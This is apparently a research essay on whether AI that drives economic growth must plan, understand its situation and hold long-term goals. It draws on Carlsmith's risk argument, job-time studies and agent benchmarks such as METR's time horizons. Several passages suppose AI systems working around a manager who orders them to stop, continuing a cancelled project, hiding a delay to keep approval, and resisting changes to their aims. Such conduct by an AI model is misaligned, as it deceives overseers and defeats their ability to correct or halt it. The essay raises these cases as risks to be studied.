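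He puts less weight on two other reasons. First, training one general planner that can pick up new jobs from a few examples may be cheaper than automating the jobs one by one, even if none of them requires a planner. He compares this to furniture making. If flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, manufacturers have an incentive to use it, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant tables. Similarly, a builder might use a general planner to match invoices and order valves because nobody sells good separate tools for those jobs. Second, planning might emerge unintentionally in a system that developers train intensively for something else, such as predicting text.

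Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Translation and protein classification don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness. A specialised system that was brilliant at cancer research but bad at hacking and persuasion would be much less dangerous than a general one, and about as useful for curing cancer. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with very little understanding of what is going on, though driving might have seemed to require a broad understanding.

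One of his doubts is weaker now than when he wrote the report in 2021. At that time, he could point out that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent achievements that include using AI to move a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is a long task, although finishing it does not show that the AI had an aim beyond it.

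The writer Gwern Branwen makes the commercial case more bluntly in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. He argues that people would rather be at their destination than have good directions, and would rather have a machine that produces money than excellent stock tips. Regulation and fear of accidents may delay autonomous agents, but he expects the pressure to use them to remain.

Buyers probably do prefer agents to advisers, and the argument fits Ide and Talamàs's finding that autonomous AI produces more than AI that can only advise. But the goals in Branwen's examples differ greatly in how long they last. A car that drives someone to an address is an agent whose goal can end on arrival, while a machine that makes money has no natural stopping point.

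Carlsmith also expects demand for AI with longer-term aims, because people and institutions have long-term goals and will want AI to run factories and companies for them. He acknowledges that people could keep the long-term goals themselves and give AI the sub-tasks, but expects competition to push them out of that role as AI gets faster. A hospital board, for example, could give an AI director a new aim each month, but it would have to spend time checking the results and deciding what to ask for next. If Catalini, Hui and Wu are right that checking is the scarce resource, the benefit of setting longer-term aims could be large.

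### Whether finishing long tasks means wanting things

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk non-profit, goes further than Carlsmith. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he notes that the AI of the time was bad at tasks such as large, novel engineering projects and didn't seem to want much, and he claims that these are more or less the same fact.

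Soares says a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps steering towards it whatever obstacles appear, and he makes no claim about feelings. A chess program wants checkmate, for example, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves. Soares thinks it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if AI became good at long tasks without behaving more like this. He adds that the system may end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it to achieve.

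His reason is that nobody can plan a long task completely in advance. A biologist would have to write down what to do after every possible result of every experiment, and the plan would soon become impossibly large. Whoever does the work has to keep reasoning as results come in, just as the hospital's project director has to work out what to do when a supplier goes bankrupt.

In the discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked why people couldn't just ask an AI at each stage which action would best serve the goal. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a system that can answer this question about one goal might answer it equally well about another. The hospital board could ask on Monday how to open the wing early and on Tuesday how to cancel it cheaply, and get good advice both times. The system would be good at working out how to reach goals without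 pursuing any of them itself.

A defender of Soares replied that wanting comes in degrees, and that a language model with the right prompt and supporting software already wants things to some extent. The critics accepted this use of the word but said it changed the argument. They reasoned that if a prompt determines what a system wants, people can change that with another prompt, and arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do so.

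The dispute is partly about two kinds of goal-directedness. A weakly goal-directed system works around obstacles until it finishes its job, then moves on to the next one. A strongly goal-directed system has an aim of its own that outlasts the job, and it tries to stop people from changing that aim. Companies have good reason to pay for the weak kind, such as a project director that finds a new supplier when the old one fails. They have no obvious use for a director that keeps trying to build after the board has cancelled the project, but the risk argument depends on something close to that. Carlsmith thinks his own argument is especially likely to mislead here, because people could rely on a weak notion of planning at one step and a strong one at another.

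Workers with short-term aims can also complete a long task. An electrician working on a hospital wing may only want to finish the shift and get paid, but the wing still opens years later. One commenter said corporations often reach long-run goals this way, and that the danger from an AI depends on how far ahead its desires extend. Another compared many of their own desires to an apple-pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to preserve itself. Someone objected that the owner's desires for money and status do persist. In an AI system, the lasting desires could belong to the user who sets the tasks, which is safer, or to the system itself as a result of training.

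The lasting aim could also belong to a combination of parts, as with the systems Carlsmith imagined running a company together. If ordinary software stores the aim and repeatedly prompts a model for the next step, people can at least read the aim and change it. Eric Drexler's proposal for an economy of specialised AI services and Bengio's for a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it are both meant to get useful work from parts that have no long-term aims.

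One commenter tried to turn the disagreement into a forecast. They gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that blind judges would prefer to a random bookshop novel at least half the time, and were 85% confident that, if so, a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another commenter pointed out that the disagreement was about what counts as "tool-like", which was undefined, and a third thought a precise definition would take many more scientific insights. Without a way to measure how tool-like a system is, success at long tasks can't settle the argument.

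### Obstacles and persistence

Another defence of Soares's view doesn't depend on how anyone defines wanting. Many things go wrong during a long task, so training on long tasks rewards a general skill at getting past obstacles. A bankrupt supplier, a missing permit and a manager who wants to stop the work can all keep a hospital wing from being finished. A system that has learned to get around the first two might also try to get around the manager, even if nobody gave it a long-term goal.

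Carlsmith adds that training on tasks with many steps in sequence seems likely to produce longer-term objectives by default. When feedback is slow, training can also favour systems that pursue quicker substitutes for the real objective. His example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which finishing a level takes so many correct steps that AI agents learn better when they also receive a reward for curiosity. Developers of an AI project director could not wait four years for each result, so they might reward it for the board's monthly approval. It could then come to care about approval itself, and hide a delay to keep it.

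A little evidence suggests that persistence is a general skill. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of abilities, including persistence and adaptability, that the researchers thought AI would need before it could do long tasks reliably. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and scores on three other tests correlated above 0.8. The researchers call these results preliminary. Better models tend to do better on most tests, so high correlations are not very surprising. They also don't show whether a persistent model would resist an instruction to stop.

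Developers can reward a system for finding a new supplier and penalise it for working around its manager. Carlsmith thinks this might be enough, but he calls it "a delicate dance". The system would have to understand how power could help with its objective and still consistently leave that out of its plans. People similarly rarely consider murder when they make plans, but as Carlsmith notes, murder would seldom help them, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it would often gain by breaking the rules. Trainers can also penalise only the misconduct they notice.

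I expect developers to have the most success with obstacles they can list in advance, such as a manager's instruction to stop. They will probably find it harder when nobody has told the system that an obstacle is there for a reason.

### Whether general intelligence has to be agentic

Genewein and colleagues, who are mostly at Google DeepMind, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. The definition doesn't mention goals, and their report doesn't cover progress in general robotics. Because the definition requires only "most" tasks, a system could meet it and still be bad at directing a four-year project.

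Their bar for superintelligence is much harder to reach without long tasks. They suggest defining it as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. But the system could consist of millions of copies, so it's unclear from this definition whether any one copy would need a ten-year goal.

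They base these informal definitions on a mathematical measure that does assume an agent. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average performance over all the tasks a computer could represent, with more weight on the simpler ones. Each task consists of an environment and a rule for giving rewards. To score well, an agent has to effectively pursue whatever goal each task rewards, which fits Christiano's picture of a system that can pursue any goal. Yet AIXI, a theoretical agent that always maximises its reward, gets the highest possible score, and Cohen's argument about reward seems to apply to a practical system built like it. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the measure literally, so it is weak evidence about what a commercially useful system must be like.

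They also expect that cognitive tasks that still need people could become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. This supports Carlsmith's argument about incentives.

### Which kinds of work need which properties

The table below uses the properties in the risk argument to rate the four capabilities that economists usually name. It assumes that AI does the work without a person making decisions along the way. The ratings are judgments based on the arguments above. Those for coordination are the least certain, because a site manager's work can range from updating a schedule to settling a feud.

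| Work on the hospital wing | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness | Long goal span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment: deciding whether a ward design will suit its nurses | Helpful: the system can choose which nurses to ask, but the verdict is a prediction | Not needed: it has to understand how wards run, not what its own shutdown would mean | Not needed: its aim can end with the verdict, even if staff move in three years later |
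| Coordination: getting the trades to work around one another | Required: it has to rearrange the work when the plumbers run late | Helpful: it does better if it knows who can give orders and what happens if the trades stop listening | Helpful: a favour from the electricians this week may have to be returned next month, though good records could cover much of this |
| Open-ended planning: re-planning the whole project for four years | Required: no one can write the full plan at the start | Required: it has to foresee what losing money, authority or the board's support would do to the project | Helpful: the board could keep the four-year aim and set monthly ones, but this takes up the board's time |
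| Dexterity: fitting oxygen pipes in a cramped ceiling | Helpful: it can try another angle when a bracket is in the way, though practised movements may be enough for routine joints | Not needed: the pipe fits or leaks whatever the robot knows about its own position | Not needed: its aim can end when the section passes its pressure test |

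## Studies of jobs: how much work is long, strategic or discretionary

A project director's job may call for the properties that worry safety researchers, but few people direct projects. Whether AI-driven growth needs systems with those properties depends partly on how much paid work resembles the director's. Researchers have studied aspects of this question for decades, often for other reasons, such as settling pay disputes. They have measured how many hours a task takes, how long it takes a manager to notice poor work, how many job adverts ask for decision-making, and how many minutes an executive spends on each activity. Results for the same job can differ widely depending on the measure.

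### Most remote tasks take less than a day

O*NET is a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In 2025, a team at a hackathon on the economics of transformative AI had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, estimate the human hours needed for each O*NET task that people can do remotely, excluding waiting time. To calibrate the estimates, the team estimated about 100 tasks by hand, then changed the model and the prompt until the answers roughly matched.

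By these estimates, people can do about 80% of the tasks in eight hours or less. Few take more than a week, and only a handful take more than six months. Among the five groups of occupations with the most remote work, only architecture and engineering had fewer than 80% of tasks that fit into a day.

The team then combined the estimates with METR's finding that AI's time horizon was doubling every seven months, and projected that AI could do nearly all remote tasks by 2030 if length were the only obstacle. Its forecast for 2026 is less clear, because it gives nearly 20% of tasks in one place and more than 60% in another. METR has since reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for one model, mostly on software work (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If length were all that mattered, AI would already succeed at least half the time on most remote tasks.

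The calibration is fairly weak. It shows that the model's estimates matched the team's guesses, but those guesses could be wrong, and the team says it would prefer experimental data. Asking workers how long their tasks take, as MIT FutureTech has done, is a more direct check. The ranges are also wide. For 90% of tasks, the high estimate is at most ten times the low one, so a task estimated at two to 20 hours could count as well measured. Three quarters of tasks take a day or less by the low estimates, and six days or less by the high ones.

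The team may also have converted units incorrectly. Its example of an ambiguous task is doing research and publishing the findings, which it estimates takes between 40 hours and one year, a ratio of 216. That ratio is correct only if a year is 8,640 hours, or 360 days of 24 hours, but a full-time employee works only about 2,000 hours a year. If the team converted other long tasks in the same way, it made them look about four times as long as they are.

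A more basic problem is that O*NET divides each job into separate tasks. A hospital project director's tasks might include negotiating with suppliers, reviewing the budget and inspecting the site, each of which takes a few hours. Opening the new wing would probably not be listed, although it is the reason for doing the rest. Tasks are sometimes too broad instead. The team points out that teaching economic theories can count as one task, although it covers a whole course of planning, lecturing, answering questions and marking.

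Leaving out waiting time is sensible for measuring effort, but it hides slow feedback. A building permit application that takes six hours to write and four months to get an answer counts as a six-hour task.

The 80% is also a share of task descriptions, which may differ a lot from the share of working time. If 80 tasks took four hours each, 20 took 100 hours each, and people did each task once, the long tasks would take up 86% of their time. But people probably repeat short tasks much more often, so the true share could be far lower. The team didn't adjust for this when estimating that AI could automate $3.72 trillion worth of work, and instead treated 80% of the tasks as 80% of the value.

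### How long before anyone notices a mistake

Jaques developed the time-span of discretion because Glacier Metals kept having disputes over pay. He measured it by interviewing managers about the work they assigned. In the original method, described by Laner and colleagues, the interviewer tried to find out when slightly substandard work would come to the manager's attention.

One of Jaques's examples is a clerk who checks invoices. The manager can't say how many the clerk should check per day, so the interviewer suggests numbers until they settle on 30 to 35. If the clerk slows down to 28 or 29, the total after two weeks is about 285 instead of at least 300, and the manager may need another week or two to be sure that something is wrong. The time-span is therefore about four weeks, although many of the invoices take only seconds to check.

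Jaques later replaced this with a simpler method, which measures time-span from the day the manager assigns a task to its target completion date. If someone has several tasks at once, the longest one determines the time-span of the job. This measure tracks feedback delay even less closely, because a mistake may show only years after the target date.

Jaques found time-spans from one day to ten years in one national organisation. He later divided jobs into levels, with boundaries at three months and at one, two, five, ten and 20 years. He also suggested that an employer's wage bill is a fixed percentage of the resources under its employees' control, and that this percentage equals the interest rate at which the employer can borrow.

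There is mixed evidence for his claim that people with similar time-spans name similar pay as fair. Richardson's *Fair Pay and Work* described a controlled experiment at Honeywell, which the book's promoters called "dramatic evidence" of a direct relationship between time-span and fair pay. *Level of work and felt fair pay* (Carraher and Chait, 1999) studied 152 public employees and found that the amount of work predicted their actual pay, and that their views of fair pay were stable over three months. This is only modest support, because pay also rises with rank, and people can hold a stable opinion for many reasons.

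Laner and colleagues found that time-span measurement worked worst for wage earners. Workers with the same time-span disagreed most about fair pay at the lowest levels, and trained interviewers often got different results for the same job. Glacier's own wage earners refused to let time-span set their pay, even as a trial. The simplest explanation is that workers also expect pay for effort, qualifications and experience. The method worked better for managers, but was still precise only to within about 20%.

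Laner and colleagues also describe a plant manager whose longest tasks, which were planning and projects such as extending the plant, took two, three and five years. Running the plant took up most of the manager's time and attention, and involved no task longer than about a year and a half. The long tasks were so small and intermittent that an interviewer could easily miss them, which would make the measured time-span about 70% too short.

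A job can have a time-span of five years even if its holder spends most of the week on work with much faster feedback. If this is common among managers, a count of jobs with long time-spans would greatly overstate how much long-horizon work there is. The studies in factories and offices are also too small to estimate the share of all work where feedback takes a year or more.

Grossman, one of Laner's co-authors, proposed measuring the resources a person can commit before someone checks their work, including their own time, their staff's time and the equipment they use. Laner and colleagues did not yet consider this a practical alternative to time-span, but thought the two measures might complement each other. For AI agents, the resources they can commit may be a better guide than time, because an agent could commit a large budget in an afternoon.

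### Decisions in job adverts

Work seems to involve much more judgment than long-term planning. Deming (2021), in *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job*, estimates that 6% of US jobs required decision-making in 1960 and 34% in 2018, with nearly half of the increase coming after 2007. He searched job adverts for words such as "judgment", "diagnosing", "problem-solving", "planning" and "strategize", and weighted the adverts to match the mix of occupations. Most of the change happened within occupations, and excluding managers changes the results little.

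Some of the increase may come from changes in the data. The adverts up to 2000 are newspaper classifieds, and those from 2007 are from Burning Glass Technologies, which classifies the text of job vacancies. Newer adverts may have more room to list skills. Employers may also have started to describe the same work in grander terms, which would also look like a change within occupations. Deming has separate evidence from wages, which doesn't depend on the wording of adverts. Managers and people in related jobs, including supervisors of frontline workers, received 15% of US wages in 1960 and 32% in recent years, though employers may now give the title of manager more freely.

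In Deming's model, a worker chooses among several actions by predicting their results. How well each action turns out depends on circumstances that the employer could not have listed in advance. The worker bases the predictions on similar past cases. Experience improves them, though each additional case helps less. If an action always gives the same result, there is nothing to predict, and the work is routine.

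Most of his examples have short horizons. A nurse decides how to help a patient who has called, a salesperson decides how to pitch to a customer, and a machinist works out why an instrument is failing. Each may learn within minutes or days whether the decision was right. The 34% also covers adverts that ask for diagnosis or problem-solving as well as those that ask for planning or strategy, so the share that ask for long-range planning is presumably much smaller.

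Learning to do these jobs is the part that takes a long time. The earnings of full-time American workers peaked in their late 30s in 1960 and now peak in their mid-50s. Deming attributes nearly all of the shift since 2000 to the growth of occupations with a lot of decision-making. He expects AI to replace people more easily as data get better, and thinks the effect could be largest where experience used to matter most. If he is right, an AI system could take over much of this work by learning from many past cases, without any long-term aim.

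Planning is also missing from a well-known list of what is hard to automate. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne name three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. The first protects the hospital's pipefitter, the second an architect, and the third a site manager. The third would also seem to protect the project director, who has to negotiate with suppliers and persuade the board. Many people who plan for a living also negotiate and persuade, so planning could have been an obstacle without being listed separately. The omission is weak evidence that planning is easy, but it shows that economists could describe which jobs were hard to automate without mentioning long horizons.

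### How managers spend their time

In the 1960s, Henry Mintzberg spent a week with five chief executives, whose jobs we would most expect to consist of long-horizon work. Their organizations ranged from a school system to a consumer goods manufacturer. Most of their activities lasted less than nine minutes, and only 10% lasted more than an hour, according to *The Modern Manager*, a University of Houston teaching slide. *What do managers do to help organizations achieve top performance?*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, reports similar results. Managers in one study did 58 different things a day, for an average of nine minutes each. Those in another worked for half an hour without interruption only nine times in four weeks.

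*CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) covered a much larger sample than Mintzberg's study and found longer episodes. It collected diaries from 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries by phoning them or their assistants every day for a week. The average activity lasted about 80 minutes. Much of the difference is probably because the diaries included only activities of more than 15 minutes, which left out most of what Mintzberg timed. The executives spent 70% of their time interacting with other people and only 4% on emergencies. They cancelled just under 10% of what they had planned for the day.

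Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School followed 27 chief executives for three months. The executives spent 72% of their working time in meetings, most of which lasted an hour or less, BloombergQuint reported. They spent 43% of their time on an agenda they set at the start of each quarter and about 36% reacting to whatever came up, according to Fortune (2018). "Reacting" is a much broader category than "emergency", which may explain why this figure is so much higher than the 4% in the diaries. The executives spent 21% of their time on strategy, according to Stealth Agents' *How CEOs Spend Their Time*, a vendor's summary that deserves less trust than the press reports.

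So even at the top of a company, strategic work happens in episodes of minutes or hours. It is short-horizon if we measure each episode, but not if we measure the whole project. Suppose the hospital's project director spends nine minutes on the phone with a bankrupt supplier, ten minutes with the ceiling fitters and half an hour with the board. Each conversation is short, but they are all part of a four-year project.

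Dividing work into short tasks doesn't change how long feedback takes to arrive. If the director makes a bad concession in the nine-minute call, the consequences may still take two years to appear. Bandiera and colleagues find that a new chief executive takes three years to make a difference to the firm's performance, so the board waits a long time to learn whether it chose well.

The diaries contain little information about how far ahead executives' goals reach. An executive who spends a whole career trying to build the largest firm in the industry could have the same calendar as one who cares only about this quarter's agenda. Mintzberg says in *The Manager's Job* that he was more interested in the pace of the work than in how issues unfold over the long term. The best hint is the quarterly agenda in Porter and Nohria's study, which suggests that executives can work towards distant results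 while restating their aims every three months. The hospital board would be doing something similar if it gave an AI director a new aim each month.

Hausenloy, in *Will AI Automate Away Your Job?*, objects that a chief executive's half-hour activities draw on years of context that a machine can't simply replicate. He compares a support specialist, who resolves requests that take five to 20 minutes each, with a systems architect in the same firm, who may spend a quarter planning one move to cloud computing and must track hundreds of dependencies. He expects AI to replace the specialist much sooner. This is plausible, but context is knowledge rather than an aim, so an AI with complete records of the last four years might handle the director's nine-minute call well even if it had started work that morning. The obstacle is that much of the context is in people's heads, and better records or recorded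 meetings would help with that more than greater agency would.

Mintzberg later argued in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debunking Management Myths* that many of the most interesting strategies emerge while managers deal with small, everyday actions. If so, a company that tries to keep strategy with people while handing thousands of these actions to AI agents would still hand over part of that strategy, perhaps without anyone deciding to. The company could end up following a strategy its managers never chose, even if each agent had only a short task and a short goal span.

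### Whether a small share can hold back growth

How much work is long-horizon depends on whether the term refers to long tasks, judgment or slow feedback. Going by the hackathon estimates, perhaps a fifth of remote tasks take more than a day and only a few percent take more than about a week. About a third of jobs involve judgment, but usually with much faster feedback than an investor or a hospital planner gets. There is no good figure for work with slow feedback. Managers earn 32% of wages, but that probably overstates the share, since it includes frontline supervisors and most managers spend most of their time on quicker matters.

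If all managers spent 21% of their time on strategy, as the 27 chief executives reportedly did, strategy would account for roughly 7% of US wages. Most managers surely spend less, but scientists, engineers and others plan too, so the true figure could be a few percentage points higher or lower. This is close to the 5% weight for planning in the invented example of the weak-link formula, where planning matters little at first but becomes a serious limit once machines do nearly everything else. The estimate doesn't account for goal span, because no one has measured how much of the work needs a worker whose own aims reach years ahead.

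Strategic work may also matter more than its share of wages suggests. Bandiera and colleagues place chief executives on a scale from "managers", who spend more time with production staff and in one-to-one meetings, to "leaders", who mostly hold meetings with several senior colleagues at once. Most fall somewhere in between. A one-standard-deviation move towards the leader end is associated with 7% higher sales, after accounting for labour and capital. The firms have 1,275 employees on average, so the difference is equal to about 90 employees' share of sales. This result is a correlation, and Bandiera and colleagues don't conclude that every firm needs a leader. They estimate that 17% of firms have the wrong type of chief executive, and that these mismatches explain 13% of the gap in labour productivity between rich and poorer countries.

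That suggests a shortage of suitable executives already holds back some output. An AI that could do the job might relieve the shortage, but the benefits would probably arrive slowly, since even the right human executive takes about three years to make a difference.

People whose jobs AI takes over could also move into strategic work, which would need only a few percent of the workforce. But experience matters most in this kind of work, and a 30-year-old accountant might need 20 years to become as good a project director as today's best. Planning could therefore stay scarce for longer than its small share of wages suggests. AI could help train directors faster without directing projects itself, for example by letting them practise on thousands of past projects and see how each decision turned out.

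## Tests of AI on paid work: does length explain failure?

Few people spend most of their week planning years ahead, but AI might still need to pursue a goal for days to finish ordinary jobs. If agents fail at paid work mainly because the work is long, companies have a reason to build systems that can pursue a goal for weeks. That ability would help much less if agents fail because they can't read a drawing or operate the software that produced it. Several research groups have given AI systems work that skilled people have also done, so we can check whether AI fails more often on longer jobs.

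### How METR builds its time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known evidence that task length matters. For most of its tasks, METR pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, and a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours.

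METR also avoids tasks that people could easily split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task in its suite is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one fault reveals another that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier faults.

The hackathon team's forecast uses the seven-month doubling time from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covers models released since 2019 and puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

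The model with a horizon of at least 16 hours is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added the model in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR has too few long tasks. Most of those behind the original horizon took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so when an agent passes nearly all of them, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered at the time, so one or two more successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data.

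METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that takes judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

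### Mistakes that add up

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of finishing a task that takes people t hours is then

P = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the agent's time horizon. With a 16-hour horizon, an agent would finish a one-hour task 96% of the time and a 16-hour task half the time. It would finish a 60-hour task, such as the animator's film, only 7% of the time.

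If Ord is right, an agent could double its horizon by making half as many mistakes, without planning any further ahead. Getting better at noticing and repairing mistakes would have the same effect. That skill is part of agency, but it doesn't require an aim that outlasts the task.

Ord's formula also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its horizon. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, had a horizon of about an hour and reached 80% at around 15 minutes, close to the formula's 19 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6 the formula gives nearly four hours, but Metavert lists about 70 minutes. The newer model seems to fail more one-hour tasks than the formula implies, given how well it does on long ones, though the confidence intervals are wide enough that this could partly be chance.

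Repeated attempts at the same task give clearer evidence that mistakes aren't purely random. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If mistakes occurred at random at the rate Ord's formula implies, fewer than one task in ten would have the same result six times in a row. So something about each task other than its length must matter a good deal.

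Measured time horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI recounts Besiroglu's point that if METR had measured chess instead of software, a similar analysis would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days.

### A much flatter curve for written work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech, a research group, tested a far wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They selected more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They had 41 models respond to written examples of these tasks and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. The raters scored each response from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would probably see it. A 7 means the manager could use the response without edits, though it only just meets the requirements.

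The models scored at least 7 in 60% of cases, at least 8 (the quality of an average worker) in about 50%, and 9 in 27%. When a task took people ten times as long, the chance of scoring at least 7 fell by only about 6.6 percentage points. In roughly half of the occupation groups, task length had no statistically detectable effect.

The table shows how much steeper METR's curves are. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time on a given task, each row gives the success rate the fitted curve predicts on a task ten times as long. The METR rows are calculated from the 50% and 80% horizons above.

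| Tasks and models | Original task | Task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | 28% |
| MIT FutureTech's written tasks, 41 models | 60% | 53% |

The main reason for the gap is probably that METR selects long tasks in which an early mistake ruins the later work, while in many long office tasks it doesn't. A report on ten suppliers takes much longer than a report on one, but an error about the third supplier needn't spoil the section on the fourth. Mertens and colleagues note that the slope of their curve can be read as a measure of how many steps in a row depend on one another, although their results don't rely on this reading.

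METR and MIT also judge success differently. METR mostly checks results automatically, for example by running a program against tests. MIT's raters judged whether a manager would accept a piece of writing, and a reader may miss mistakes in a response that would take a day to check. If raters miss more mistakes on longer tasks, MIT's curve looks flatter than it should. METR also timed people on most of its tasks, while MIT asked its raters how long the work would take. Errors in these estimates put some short tasks among the long ones and some long tasks among the short ones, which also flattens the curve.

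Time horizons are hard to interpret when success depends little on task length. Mertens and colleagues found that the best models' success on 90-minute tasks rose only from about 60% to 70% in 15 months. Because the curve of success against length is so flat, raising it by ten points is equivalent to moving it more than 40-fold along the time axis, or about one doubling every 2.8 months. This is why they also report that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. The modest rise in success is the more useful figure. If the trend continues, they expect the best models to succeed on 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, but they call this an upper bound because progress may slow.

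Even in METR's own data, difficulty doesn't rise steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 of the tasks and found that AI does about as well on 30-minute tasks as on two-minute ones. Longer tasks become steadily harder only outside that range. Moving a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

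### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index*, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete paid projects, mostly freelance work. Human graders compare the agent's work on each project with a professional's, and the agent passes if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. When the index launched in 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects.

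In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave new scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5 because graders initially had only 218 of its projects to mark when the US government restricted access to the model. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* says the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects. The 16.1% and 14.6% figures fit 35 passes out of 218 and 240 projects respectively, and 15.8% would fit 38 out of 240.

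Some of the improvement may come from more time and better tools. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones get up to 24 hours, a graphics processor if needed, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. The default budget is $50 per project, and $150 for Fable 5, while the freelancers' work cost $633 on average. The longer time limit and extra software did not help much on their own, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored only about 4%.

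Length is a poor predictor of failure on these projects. The Center for AI Safety found that an agent's chance of passing stays flat or rises slightly as the human hours increase, so it decided not to calculate time horizons. METR's horizons also predict too high a pass rate. If Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, Ord's formula gives it at least a 50% chance on projects that take people 12 hours or less. Half of the 240 projects took 11.5 hours or less, so it should pass at least a quarter of them all, but it passed 4.17%. With so few passes, a moderate effect of length could be hard to detect, but an effect as strong as the one METR found should probably show up.

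OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, but the tasks leave out the messy files and conversations of a normal office. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to find what it needs in a cluttered set of files. To build the test, the AI training company Mercor had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spend five to ten days on invented projects, which produced 33 sets of files averaging 166 files each (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026). The professionals then wrote 480 tasks based on these files, and an agent passes a task only if it meets every point on a checklist.

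*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, Epoch AI, February 2026) reviews these three tests. The table shows the best scores at that time.

| Test | Average time for people | What the agent gets | Pass mark | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remote Labor Index* | 29 hours | A brief and the files it needs | At least as good as the professional's work | 4% |
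| GDPval | 7 hours | A brief and the files it needs | Wins or ties against the professional's work | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | A brief and many irrelevant files | Every point on the checklist | 30% |

AI did much worse on the two-hour tasks in APEX-Agents than on the seven-hour tasks in GDPval, so task length can't explain the order of the scores. Messy files may be part of what makes the work difficult. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

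But the two percentages aren't on the same scale. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. If two equally good professionals were compared and tied just as often, each would score 57%. On APEX-Agents, a professional who did every task properly should score close to 100%. The professionals who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks also tried them on leading agents while writing them, and reviewers made some harder, so the test contains more of what AI is bad at than ordinary office work does. Researchers could measure the effect of mess directly by giving agents the same tasks with and without the irrelevant files.

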